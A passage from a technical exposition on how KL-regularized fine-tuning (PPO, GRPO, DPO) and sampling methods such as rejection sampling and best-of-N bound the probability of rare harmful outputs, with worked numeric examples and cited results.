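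Keeping harm within twice the tilt's bound requires a gap of at most about 1.4 millionths, which is too small to measure. The gap is $\beta\log Z$ minus the policy's average adjusted reward, and estimating $\log Z$ that precisely could take 170 billion base outputs. A developer who has a detector for the harm would do better to count harmful outputs from the trained model. If the detector finds none in about 200,000 outputs, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.0015%. This limit applies only to harm that the detector recognizes.

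The same gap allows more harm at lower temperatures, because the radius of the ball is $\varepsilon/\beta$. With a pass/fail reward and a base pass rate $s$ of 20%, the $1/s$ limit keeps a one-in-a-million harm below five in a million under an exact tilt. At a temperature of 0.001, a gap of 0.01 gives a radius of 10 nats, and the worst-case probability of that harm rises to 85%. For recipes with very weak penalties, the $1/s$ limit is therefore reassuring only if optimization is nearly perfect.

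For common harms, the gap bound can be quite informative. The earlier clinical-note policy, which writes padded notes 10% of the time, has a penalized score of 0.345 at $\beta = 0.5$, compared with 0.324 for the base and 0.366 for the tilt. Its gap to the tilt is 0.022, or 0.044 nats after dividing by $\beta$. The tilt writes padded notes 3.6% of the time, and a policy with this gap could write them at most 10.2% of the time, just above the actual rate. Training raised the score about halfway from the base to the tilt, but it also made padded notes almost three times as common as they are under the tilt.

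### Wrong objectives and imperfect optimization

A gap of 0.01 can also come from an error in the objective, and then it is far less dangerous. Suppose the developers exactly optimize a flawed objective that differs from the intended one by at most $\zeta$ on every output. As with a revised reward model, the odds of any harm then differ from those under the intended tilt by a factor of at most $e^{2\zeta/\beta}$, and the gap under the intended objective is at most $\zeta^2/(2\beta)$.

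With $\zeta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, that gap can be as large as 0.01. The factor on the odds is 1.49, so harm stays below about 11 in a million. An optimization error of the same size allows harm of up to 3,800 in a million.

If the flawed objective also stays between 0 and 1, the original odds bound of 7.4 in a million applies directly, however wrong the objective is. Kang's proof of the density-ratio limits likewise requires a fitted reward model to be bounded, but does not require it to be accurate.

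Optimization errors have no such limit. Any policy that gives every base output some probability is the exact tilt of the objective $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, but the range of this objective can be large. A network trained to slightly short of the optimum may be the exact tilt of an objective that gives some rare output a score of 4, even though the developers' highest score is 1.

There is a condition under which an imperfectly trained policy keeps most of the guarantee. If the adjusted rewards of all outputs lie within an interval of length $s$, then the density ratios relative to the tilt differ from each other by a factor of at most $e^{s/\beta}$, and

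$$\frac{q}{1-q} \;\le\; e^{a + s/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In the running example, harm stays within twice the tilt's bound as long as $s$ is at most 0.35. This tolerance is much looser than an average gap of 1.4 millionths, but it must hold for every output, including those nobody has sampled.

Not all optimization errors are harmful. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi^*)$, and Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) note in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that policies trained this way may drop whole regions of the target distribution. In the running example, a policy that leaves out outputs worth 10% of the tilt's probability and keeps the others in proportion has a gap of 0.053. This gap is five times larger than the one that allowed harm in one output in 260, yet no output becomes more than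 11% more likely than under the tilt.

### Testing whether the adjusted reward is constant

At the exact tilt, every output to a given prompt has the same adjusted reward, $\beta\log Z$. Developers can check this on samples using only each output's score and its log-probabilities under the two models. For the trained clinical-note policy, the adjusted rewards are 0.37 for the short note, 0.44 for the full note and $-0.15$ for the padded one. The padded note's value is low because the policy produces that note too often for its score.

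Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, turn this property into a training loss. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that supplied the sampled outputs, which may be an older copy of the policy. Their loss is

$$J_\mu(\pi) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[e^{\tilde r/\beta}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\tilde r].$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the adjusted reward is constant. When the samples come from the policy itself, the expectation inside the logarithm equals $Z$, so the loss is exactly the optimality gap. Otherwise they prove that

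$$\varepsilon \;\le\; C\,J_\mu(\pi), \qquad C = \max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

The proof rewrites the loss as $\beta$ times the average of $e^z - z - 1$, where $z = (\tilde r - \nu)/\beta$ and $\nu$ is the constant that minimizes the average. Because this function is non-negative, averaging it over $\pi$ instead of $\mu$ can increase the average by a factor of at most $C$.

The test cannot detect problems in outputs that the sample misses. For example, the worst policy with a gap of 0.01 is harmful 0.38% of the time, but if the samples come from the base, harmful outputs are so rare that the population loss is only 2.6 millionths. The guarantee still holds and is almost exact here, because $C$ is 3,810 and multiplying it by the loss gives 0.01. But $C$ is then the policy's density-ratio cap relative to the base, and anyone who knew it could bound the harm by multiplying it by $p$, without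 running the test.

Sampling from the trained policy makes $C$ equal to 1, but a small sample can still miss the harmful outputs. In groups of eight outputs, 97% would contain no harmful output and would give a loss of exactly zero. A sample needs about 790 outputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Zhang and Zhang also prove that the expected loss on finite groups is at most the population loss, so small groups understate the gap on average. Their training code discards groups in which every answer passes or every answer fails, so the loss in a training log differs from the loss in the theorem.

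The test is more useful if it also checks individual log density ratios. Under a tilt with $a = 2$, no output can have a log ratio above 2, so a single higher value proves that the policy is not that tilt. The harmful outputs of the worst policy have a log ratio of 8.2.

Comparing the level of the adjusted reward with an independent estimate of $\log Z$ can also reveal a departure from the tilt that doesn't show up in the loss. Suppose the policy has moved probability to outputs outside the sample but kept the sampled ones in the right proportions. The sampled outputs then all have the same adjusted reward, so the loss is zero, but that reward is above $\beta\log Z$. For the policy that is harmful 0.38% of the time, the difference is 0.0038 nats, and detecting it could take on the order of 100,000 base outputs even if the network fitted all the safe outputs perfectly.

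Both this comparison and a direct measurement of the gap depend on an accurate estimate of $\log Z$. An estimate that is too low makes the gap look smaller than it is, although the same error is conservative when bounding the density-ratio cap. Zhao and colleagues therefore calculate both upper and lower bounds on $\log Z$, using an exact sample from the target distribution for the upper bound.

One test of the method used a small story-writing model. The target was the base model's distribution restricted to stories that a classifier rated toxic with more than 99% confidence. Drawing exact samples could require generating hundreds of thousands of base stories, and estimates based on reweighting base samples generally included no qualifying story at all. The bounds became tight after an auxiliary function was trained to predict, from a partial story, how likely the completed story was to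 qualify. At $a = 2$, exact samples are much easier to get, since accepting each base output with probability $e^{-(r_{\max}-r)/\beta}$ keeps at least 13.5% of them.

The loss works well as a training method. Zhang and Zhang trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems for 8,000 updates at a temperature of 0.01, using groups of eight answers. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 46.6%, compared with 42.6% for GRPO and 45.1% for AGRO, an earlier method that minimizes the variance of the adjusted reward. However, they reset the reference model every 160 updates, and accuracy was only 33.0% with a fixed reference. The resets divide training into fifty rounds. If each round were exact, together they would be equivalent to one tilt of the original model at a temperature of 0.0002, where $a$ is 5,000 for a pass/fail reward. The odds bound excludes nothing for this more accurate run.

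### Where PPO and GRPO end up

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, subtracts a KL estimate from the reward. GRPO puts the estimate directly into the loss and differentiates it. This difference determines which policy training converges to.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared four combinations using the k1 and k3 estimators. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with KL coefficients from 0.05 to 1.

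| Estimator and placement | Expected gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, as in PPO | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss, as in GRPO | That of a KL in the opposite direction for each token | Stable |

Only the PPO placement of the KL penalty trains the policy toward the tilt. With the k1 estimator in the loss, the penalty has no effect on average, even if the configuration file lists a coefficient of 0.5, so no density-ratio cap applies. An auditor should therefore read the training code as well as the settings.

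At a coefficient of 0.05, the PPO placement produced more accurate models than the GRPO placement. The average relative improvement for Qwen was 6.2% on mathematics questions and 19.1% on physics, chemistry and biology questions, and for Llama it was 15.9% and 3.7%. These results do not measure the distance to the tilt. Shah and colleagues point out that all four gradients are biased when the outputs come from an older copy of the model, a common practice in large training runs because it saves time.

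Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, measured the policy's distance from the tilt, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi^*)$, in a problem small enough to calculate the tilt exactly. The problem had 100 possible outputs with random rewards. The policy started at the base and learned from four sampled outputs per update, and Tang and Munos repeated each experiment 100 times. With the correct gradient, the distance fell and then levelled off, at a lower value when each update used more samples. With k1 or k3 in the loss, the policy got no closer to the tilt than the base had been.

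The k3 version converged to a different distribution,

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_0(y)}{\lambda - r(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The reason is that k3 consists of k1 plus a correction that averages to zero. Differentiating k1 contributes nothing on average, so all the regularization comes from the correction, which was only there to reduce noise.

This distribution has a density-ratio cap that holds for every base only when the penalty is strong enough that $a < 1$. The base average of $\beta/(\lambda - r)$ is 1, so $\lambda - r_{\min}$ must be at least $\beta$, and when $a < 1$ no density ratio exceeds $1/(1-a)$. In the running example, an objective that scores 1 on harm and 0 on everything else gives a policy that is harmful 50% of the time, whereas the exact tilt is harmful 7.4 times in a million.

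GRPO's normalization of rewards makes the resulting policy more extreme. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) derives the policies that further training would leave unchanged. Such a policy divides each output's base probability by $1 - A/\beta$, where $A$ is the output's expected normalized reward minus the policy's average. As $A$ approaches $\beta$, the divisor approaches zero, so the output's probability relative to the base grows without limit. The paper also solves the case of two possible answers where one always scores higher. The final probability of the higher-scoring answer is at least $1-\beta$ with groups of two, and at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$ with very large groups. Neither bound depends on that answer's base probability.

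| KL coefficient | Groups of two | Very large groups | Exact tilt, $p = 10^{-6}$, reward gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 80% | 0.00074% |
| 0.04 | 96% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |

At $\beta = 0.04$, the default in a popular training library when Vojnovic and Yun wrote, a one-in-a-million answer ends up with nearly all the probability under either method. At 0.5, an exact tilt would prevent this but GRPO would not. Vojnovic and Yun show that replacing GRPO's penalty with the intended KL restores an exponential form. For groups of two, the odds of the favoured answer then rise by a factor of exactly $e^{1/\beta}$. With very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation can still push that answer's probability to 1 when $\beta$ is small, so a developer who wants the ordinary tilt should also remove that step.

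These results describe where training would end, and real runs may stop well before that. The derivation ignores GRPO's clipping of updates and treats each answer as a single choice, while implementations apply the penalty to each token. The algorithm also can't reinforce a harmful output until it has sampled it. A run of 8,000 updates with 256 answers each, like those of Zhang and Zhang, draws about two million answers and would encounter a one-in-a-million harm about twice. Sampling the harm so rarely makes a takeover less likely but does not provide a bound, since a network can also learn a harmful behaviour from similar but more common outputs.

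The difference between the penalties also matters less when the policy stays close to the base. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with a coefficient of 0.001 and found that the correct gradient and k3 in the loss gave similar rewards at similar KL. They suggest that the two directions of the KL are nearly equal when the policy is this close to the base. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, the two models started much further apart, and the correct gradient reduced the KL steadily while k3 made little progress. But a small measured KL is only weak reassurance about rare harms, since the policy that is harmful 0.38% of the time is only 0.028 nats from the base.

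Summing the token gradients gives an incomplete gradient, even when each one is correct. The sum leaves out how an early token affects which later tokens the model will see, and therefore their KL. In the imitation experiment, gradients that included this effect reduced the KL faster than the best token-level version.

### DPO and outputs outside the data

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the formula for the tilt. If the policy is an exact tilt, the difference in reward between two outputs is $\beta$ times the difference between their log density ratios, and $Z$ cancels. DPO therefore trains the network on pairs of a chosen and a rejected output, with the loss

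$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right),$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen output, $y_l$ is the rejected one and $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

Because the normalizer cancels, the loss does not change if the probabilities of both responses in a pair fall by the same factor. Suppose the clinical-note data only compare short notes with full ones. A policy that writes short notes with probability 0.052 and full notes with probability 0.048 has exactly the same loss as the tilt, since the ratio is the same, but it writes padded notes 90% of the time. The adjusted rewards of the short and full notes are equal, so a test on the training data would show no spread. However, both are 1.50, which is above the objective's maximum of 1.0 and therefore impossible for any tilt.

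Several groups have found that trained models move in this direction. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses declined gradually during training, which implies that other responses gained probability. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses both fell over a test set, although some individual responses became more likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report the effect and describes it as a tendency for both probabilities to go to zero.

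Harm depends more on where the lost probability goes than on how much is lost. If it spreads over all other outputs in proportion to their base probabilities, a rare harm stays rare. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) gives some support for this, since in its experiment an output that was already likely before DPO gained probability. But the DPO loss does not enforce that pattern, and these measurements track the probabilities of particular responses, not the rate of any rare harm. A developer who uses DPO therefore cannot infer a density-ratio cap from the value of $\beta$. Checking the log density ratios on samples from the trained model gives better evidence, but it does not guarantee a cap either.

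### How fast the gap shrinks with data

Theorists have studied how quickly a learner can approach the tilt when it has to discover the rewards by trial and error. They measure *KL-regularized regret*, the sum of the optimality gaps of the learner's policy in each round. Dividing this sum by the number of rounds gives the average gap.

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that chooses one of $K$ outputs in each of $T$ rounds and receives a noisy reward. The algorithm estimates each output's mean reward, adds a bonus that shrinks as the output is tried more often, limits the result to between 0 and 1, and then samples from the exact tilt of these estimates. When the penalty is strong, the total regret is at most of order $(K/\beta)\log^2 T$, ignoring other logarithmic factors. The paper proves a lower bound of order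 $(K/\beta)\log T$, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. When $1/\beta$ exceeds $\sqrt{T/K}$, the regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, as it would be without a penalty.

For 100 possible outputs at a temperature of 0.5, reaching an average gap of 1.4 millionths would take about 140 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At a temperature of 0.001, the learner would stay in the slower regime for the first 100 million rounds. A language model has far more than 100 possible replies, although the learner can use what it learns from one reply to judge similar ones.

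The harm bound holds even before the regret becomes small. Every policy the algorithm uses is an exact tilt of scores between 0 and 1, so the odds bound applies from the first round. The algorithm gives untried outputs the top score, which raises the probability of rare outputs relative to common ones with lower estimates, but the odds bound already covers this increase.

Learning which output is best is much easier than learning the whole tilted distribution. Earlier work showed that the optimality gap for reward models fitted to $n$ comparisons falls in proportion to $1/n$. Kang proves that the expected loss from picking the model's top-ranked output falls exponentially in $n$ if the true reward is among the candidate rewards and the best output leads by a fixed margin. A reward model that reliably picks the best output may therefore still give a policy some distance from the intended tilt.

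Real reward models cannot represent the true reward exactly. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that they can. For problems with a single choice per prompt, it measures misspecification by the largest error, over all prompts and outputs, of the candidate reward function that minimizes this error. The algorithm adds this error to its bonus, so the error must be given in advance, and the regret bound contains an extra term for it. For tasks with several steps, the theorem also assumes that the learner's confidence estimates are valid.

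More data cannot remove this part of the gap, but because it comes from the objective, it changes the odds of harm by a factor of at most $e^{2\zeta/\beta}$. All of these rates assume that the learner can sample exactly from the tilt of its current estimates. For large language models, approximate training replaces this exact sampling.

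## Sampling methods that approximate the tilt

Developers can also sample from the tilted policy, or something close to it, without training anything. For each request, a short program draws several outputs from the unchanged base model, scores them and chooses which one to return. The harm bound follows from the program's rule for choosing, so nobody has to measure how close a trained network came to the optimum. This method takes extra computation on every request.

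### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws from the tilt exactly:

1. Draw an output $y$ from the base.
2. Calculate its acceptance probability, $g(y) = e^{-(r_{\max}-r(y))/\beta}$.
3. Return $y$ with that probability. Otherwise discard it and go back to step 1.

A round returns $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)\,g(y)$, which is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so the returned output is a sample from the tilted policy. The program doesn't need to calculate $Z$.

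A round succeeds with probability $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]$, so the expected number of draws is

$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]} = \frac{e^{r_{\max}/\beta}}{Z},$$

which is the density-ratio cap. For the three clinical notes at $\beta = 0.5$, the program accepts 20% of short notes, 45% of full notes and every padded note, and it needs 3.55 draws on average. In the running example it needs at most 7.4. The average number of draws on a prompt is therefore a direct estimate of the cap for that prompt, and the prompts that cost the most to serve are also the ones with the weakest guarantee. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) calls this quantity the peak ratio and shows that it is close to $e^{1/\beta}$ when high scores are rare under the base.

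Textbooks usually write the acceptance probability as $w(y)/M$, where $w$ is the tilt's density ratio and $M$ is any number at least as large as the cap. The expected number of draws is then $M$. Setting $M$ to the exact cap gives the rule above, while the cruder choice $M = e^a$ gives the same distribution but takes more draws on average.

Developers may not know the true maximum score for a prompt. Suppose they use 1 because the judge's scale ends there, but no output to this prompt scores above 0.7. The distribution is still right, but the expected number of draws per accepted output rises by a factor of $e^{0.3/\beta}$, which is 1.8 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 400 at 0.05. If they set the maximum too low instead, the program always accepts outputs that score above it, and the result is an exact tilt of the objective clipped at that level. The first mistake slows sampling and the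 second lowers reward, but neither weakens the harm bound.

A program also needs a limit on the number of draws. With a limit of 16 and $a = 2$, all the draws fail at most 9.8% of the time. If the program then returns a fresh output from the base, its overall distribution is a mixture of the tilt and the base, so the odds bound still holds.

At low temperatures, the average number of draws depends on how often the base policy does well. With a pass/fail reward and a 20% pass rate, rejection sampling amounts to redrawing until an output passes, which takes five draws on average. If we don't know how often the base policy does well, the only bound on this average is $e^a$. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) applies rejection sampling at each of $T$ steps of generation, which raises the bound to $e^a\,T$ draws, and describes strong optimization by this method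 as infeasible.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-$N$ sampling draws $N$ outputs from the base, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. It can return a harmful output only if at least one of the $N$ candidates is harmful. Each candidate is harmful with probability $p$, so

$$q \;\le\; \Pr(\text{at least one harmful candidate}) \;\le\; Np.$$

The same argument applies to any other event, including a single output, so the density-ratio cap is $N$. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses this cap to control the effect of a judge's mistakes.

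The proof doesn't use the scores, so the bound holds whatever the judge's range or flaws, even if it favors harmful candidates. The candidates don't have to be independent, as long as each one on its own follows the base distribution. With $N = 16$, a harm with base probability $p$ of one in a million has a probability of at most 16 in a million after selection. If the candidates are independent and the judge always prefers harmful outputs, the probability is exactly $1-(1-p)^{16}$, which is just under 16 in a million.

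For a pass/fail reward with base pass rate $s$, the cap is often much lower. If the program draws independent candidates and breaks ties at random, a passing output becomes

$$\frac{1-(1-s)^N}{s}$$

times as likely. At a 20% pass rate this is 4.9 for 16 candidates, and it never exceeds 5. A tie-breaking rule that favours some kind of output, such as the longest reply, can bring the cap back up to $N$.

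### The KL divergence of best-of-N

Papers have often reported the KL of best-of-$N$ from the base as $\log N - (N-1)/N$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal et al., 2025) proves that this formula is only an upper bound, assuming finitely many outputs with distinct scores. In its counterexample, the base produces two outputs with equal probability, and the KL stays below $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats, for every $N$, while the formula grows without limit.

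The formula comes from treating scores as continuous, so that a base output's rank, written as a number $u$ between 0 and 1, is uniformly distributed. The highest of $N$ ranks then has density $Nu^{N-1}$, and the KL is the average of $\log(Nu^{N-1})$ under that density. The average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$, so the KL is $\log N - (N-1)/N$.

Mroueh extends the upper bound to infinite output spaces and to objectives that give different outputs the same score, provided that selection doesn't change the relative frequencies of outputs with equal scores. The bound is exact when no two outputs share a score and the cumulative distribution function of the scores is continuous and strictly increasing.

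The upper limit on KL holds for any rule that chooses among $N$ independent candidates. An event with base probability $t$ has probability at most $1-(1-t)^N$ after selection, and best-of-$N$ on a continuous score reaches this bound for every set of top-ranked outputs at once. No other rule can therefore spread the density ratio $w$ out further. KL is the average of the convex function $w \log w$ under the base policy, so no other rule can have a larger KL.

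For long replies, the formula is close to exact. Beirami and colleagues show that it is too high by at most $2N(N-1)$ times the base probability of the most likely reply. If no reply has a probability above one in a million, the error for 16 candidates is below 0.0005 nats.

At $N = 16$ the formula gives a KL divergence of 1.84 nats. An arbitrary policy at that divergence could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to 16.5%, about 10,000 times the maximum of 16 in a million under best-of-16 sampling. A report on a best-of-$N$ system should therefore state $N$, since both the KL divergence and the tighter bound can be calculated from it.

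The same problem occurs in the clinical notes at higher probabilities. Best-of-4 produces short notes 24% of the time, full notes 72% and padded notes 3.9%. The tilt at $\beta = 0.5$ has nearly the same share of padded notes, 3.6%. But best-of-4 has a KL of 0.45 nats, almost five times the tilt's 0.094, because it moves so much probability from short notes to full ones. That shift is harmless, and best-of-4 has an average completeness score of 0.52, compared with 0.41 for the tilt.

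Best-of-$N$ can also suppress low-scoring outputs to less than $e^{-a}$ times their base probability, which is the lowest a tilt can go. Under the assumptions of Beirami and colleagues, the probability of returning $y$ is $F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$, where $F(y)$ is the base probability of scoring no higher than $y$ and $F^-(y)$ is the probability of scoring strictly lower. The density ratio is therefore at most $N F(y)^{N-1}$. With 16 candidates, an output in the bottom half of the ranking keeps at most 0.05% of its original probability. This helps if the judge reliably ranks harmful outputs low, but it also suppresses any rare, valuable output that the judge ranks low.

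### When the factor of N fails

The cap covers one choice among $N$ draws from the base. Some common variations break it.

- **Choosing several times within one reply.** A program can choose the best of $N$ continuations for each paragraph. Beirami and colleagues note that this kind of method reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL with about a tenth of the candidates. But the caps multiply, so best-of-4 over ten paragraphs has a cap of $4^{10}$, about a million. If a one-in-a-million harm needs a particular choice in all ten paragraphs, each with a base probability of 25%, a judge that favours those choices raises it to 2.3%.
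- **Revising candidates.** If the model writes its second candidate after seeing the first, the second does not follow the base distribution, and the proof no longer applies to it.
- **Training on the selected outputs.** Beirami and colleagues mention that Llama 2's developers used best-of-$N$ outputs as a teacher for further fine-tuning. A network trained this way only approximates best-of-$N$, and nothing in the training caps its density ratios.
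- **Repeated requests.** An attacker who submits the same prompt 1,000 times to a best-of-16 system is choosing among 16,000 base outputs. The chance of getting at least one harmful reply can reach 1.6% if the base rate on that prompt is one in a million.

The base rate $p$ must also come from single draws with the same system prompt and sampling settings as the candidates. Raising the sampling temperature to get more varied candidates changes the base policy, so the developer needs to measure $p$ again.

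### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-$N$ restores the temperature $\beta$ by picking one of the $N$ candidates at random, with weights proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. At very high temperatures the choice is nearly uniform, so the method nearly matches the base policy, and at very low temperatures it becomes ordinary best-of-$N$. People usually use it because it approaches the tilt as $N$ grows, but its harm bound holds at every $N$.

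Suppose that $k$ of the $N$ candidates are harmful. The program is most likely to return one of them if they all have the highest possible score and the others all have the lowest, so

$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid k) \;\le\; \frac{k\,e^a}{k\,e^a + N - k}.$$

For $k \ge 1$ the denominator is at least $N - 1 + e^a$. Replacing it with that value, and using the fact that the average of $k$ is $Np$, gives

$$q \;\le\; p\,\frac{N e^a}{N-1+e^a} \;\le\; p\,\min(N,\,e^a).$$

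With $N = 16$ and $a = 2$, the factor is 5.28, so the probability of a one-in-a-million harm is at most 5.3 in a million, compared with at most 7.4 in a million under the exact tilt and 16 in a million under best-of-16.

This bound can exceed 100% for common harms, but the odds bound also holds. $\Pr(\text{harm} \mid k)$ is at most the odds bound with $p$ replaced by $k/N$, the harmful share of the pool. The odds bound is concave in $k/N$, which averages $p$, so the overall harm probability is at most the odds bound for $p$. Soft best-of-$N$ therefore satisfies the exact tilt's harm guarantee for every event and every $N$, even if the candidates are correlated. The matching lower bound holds by convexity, so at $a = 2$ the method cannot reduce a rare harm below about 0.135 times its base rate.

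*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) derives the factor $Ne^a/(N-1+e^a)$ and uses its logarithm as a bound on KL. Phan and colleagues criticize this bound for ignoring how likely high-scoring outputs are under the base. At $N = 16$ and $a = 2$, the bound is 1.66 nats, while the exact tilt's KL can never exceed 0.474. But the criticism does not affect the factor's use as a cap on the density ratio, because the ratio can come arbitrarily close to the factor when one very rare output has the top score and all others have the bottom score.

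The table gives upper limits on harmful outputs per million for a base rate of one in a million.

| $a$ | Exact tilt | Soft best-of-16 | Soft best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 21,600 | 16 | 957 |
| 25 | over 999,900 | 16 | 1,000 |

At $a = 25$, roughly the value for *DeepSeekMath* if its reward spanned 1, the exact tilt can be harmful almost every time, while the probability of harm under soft best-of-16 cannot exceed 16 in a million. Soft best-of-16 is safer here because 16 candidates are far too few to approximate the tilt. Drawing more candidates at a low temperature brings the distribution closer to the tilt but weakens the guarantee.

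### Approximation error and harm

Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, prove how fast the method converges. For an objective on $[0,1]$, with $\pi_N$ as the distribution of the returned output,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \parallel \pi_N) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sinh^2\!\Big(\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big).$$

A proof shows that no bound can shrink faster than $1/N$ in general, where $N$ is the number of candidates. Bringing the bound below 0.1 nats takes 14 candidates at a temperature of 0.5 and about 55,000 at a temperature of 0.1.

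A more detailed version of the theorem replaces the right-hand side with $\log(1 + V/N)$, where $V$ is the variance of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the base policy divided by the square of its mean. For a pass/fail reward with a 20% pass rate, $V$ never exceeds 4, so 40 candidates keep the bound below 0.1 nats at any temperature.

This theorem constrains rare harms only weakly, because the divergence it bounds is averaged over the tilt's outputs rather than the sampler's. For 16 candidates at $\beta = 0.5$, the bound on that divergence is 0.086 nats. A policy that close to the tilt in this direction could be harmful 8.3% of the time even if the tilt were never harmful. The guarantee of 5.3 in a million comes from the selection procedure, which the theorem does not use.

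A bound based on the optimality gap is similarly pessimistic. For a pass/fail objective with a 20% base pass rate, again with 16 candidates and $\beta = 0.5$, the exact tilt passes 64.9% of the time and soft best-of-16 passes 60.4% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.0022. If this were a trained network and we knew only its gap and that $a = 2$, we would have to allow for a one-in-a-million harm rising to 1,100 in a million (0.11%). This is pessimistic for soft best-of-$N$ because its errors cannot concentrate on an output that the base hardly ever produces.

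Phan and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of soft best-of-$N$ from the base is never larger than that of the exact tilt, for any number of candidates and even if the objective is unbounded. The average of the self-normalized KL estimate described earlier is also an upper bound on the sampler's KL. In their simulations, averaging the estimate over 16 candidate pools usually gave a reliable upper bound, and the average over 64 pools was very close to the true average.

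### Experiments with imperfect reward models

The harm bounds limit how bad selection can get, but they don't show how good a value of $N$ or $\beta$ is for ordinary quality when the judge makes mistakes.

Sriraman and Block analyse this for the win rate, which is how often a system's outputs beat those of the base. If the judge misorders 1% of pairs of base outputs, the judge's estimate of the win rate for best-of-16 can be off by up to 16 percentage points, because selection can make the misjudged outputs up to 16 times as common. But a pool with too few candidates may not include a good output. They prove that best-of-$N$, with the best choice of $N$, is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible worst-case performance for any method that only samples from the base and scores the results. They also propose returning a random candidate from the top $1/M$ of the pool. This is a form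 of quantilizer, and it makes outputs at most $M$ times as common, however many candidates the program draws.

The possible benefit of a larger $N$ levels off quickly. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-$N$ can beat a base output at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time, which is 94% for 16 candidates and 99.9% for 1,000. Going from 16 to 1,000 candidates also raises the cap on harm more than sixtyfold.

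Aminian and colleagues tested whether soft best-of-$N$ helps when the reward model is poor. They generated replies with OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, to prompts from AttaQ, a dataset designed to expose safety weaknesses. They selected among the replies with either a strong reward model, ArmoRM 8B, or a weaker one, Beaver 7B, and GPT-4o rated the selected replies for harmlessness from 0 to 2. With the weaker reward model, performance got worse at large $N$, and soft best-of-$N$ reduced the decline. Their theory predicts this, because always picking the highest-scoring reply works best when the reward model has no errors, but some intermediate temperature works best when it is inaccurate.

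The experiment measures average harmlessness on adversarial prompts, where harm is common, so it does not test the bounds for rare harms. The instructions to GPT-4o were also inconsistent, since they defined scores of 0, 1 and 2 but asked for an answer of 1, 2 or 3.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* studies how much selection a judge can support, given the amount of its training data. The true objective was a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers used its preferences to train judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then selected from pools of 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, using either best-of-$N$ or exponential weights.

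For each judge, the researchers recorded the highest true score reached at any $N$. The gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest judge, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation with best-of-$N$ and 99.1% with tilting. A plain logarithm fitted that judge almost as well, at 99.0% and 98.8%, so the exact shape remains uncertain. The pattern also held, with a somewhat looser fit, when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the preference labels.

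The paper's theory explains the slow growth. If true scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\delta,\ \log(1+2\rho M)\}},$$

where $\delta$ is the KL budget, $M$ is now the number of comparisons and $\rho$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $\delta$ exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget cannot raise this limit, and it risks exploiting the judge's errors. Even with $\rho = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from the data by only 37%.

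The cap on harm rises in proportion to the number of samples, while the average score rises much more slowly. With normally distributed scores and a perfect judge, best-of-16 raises the average score by 1.8 standard deviations and best-of-8,192 raises it by about 3.8. The larger pool roughly doubles the gain but raises the cap on harm 512-fold. For a harm with a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy, the cap reaches 0.8%.

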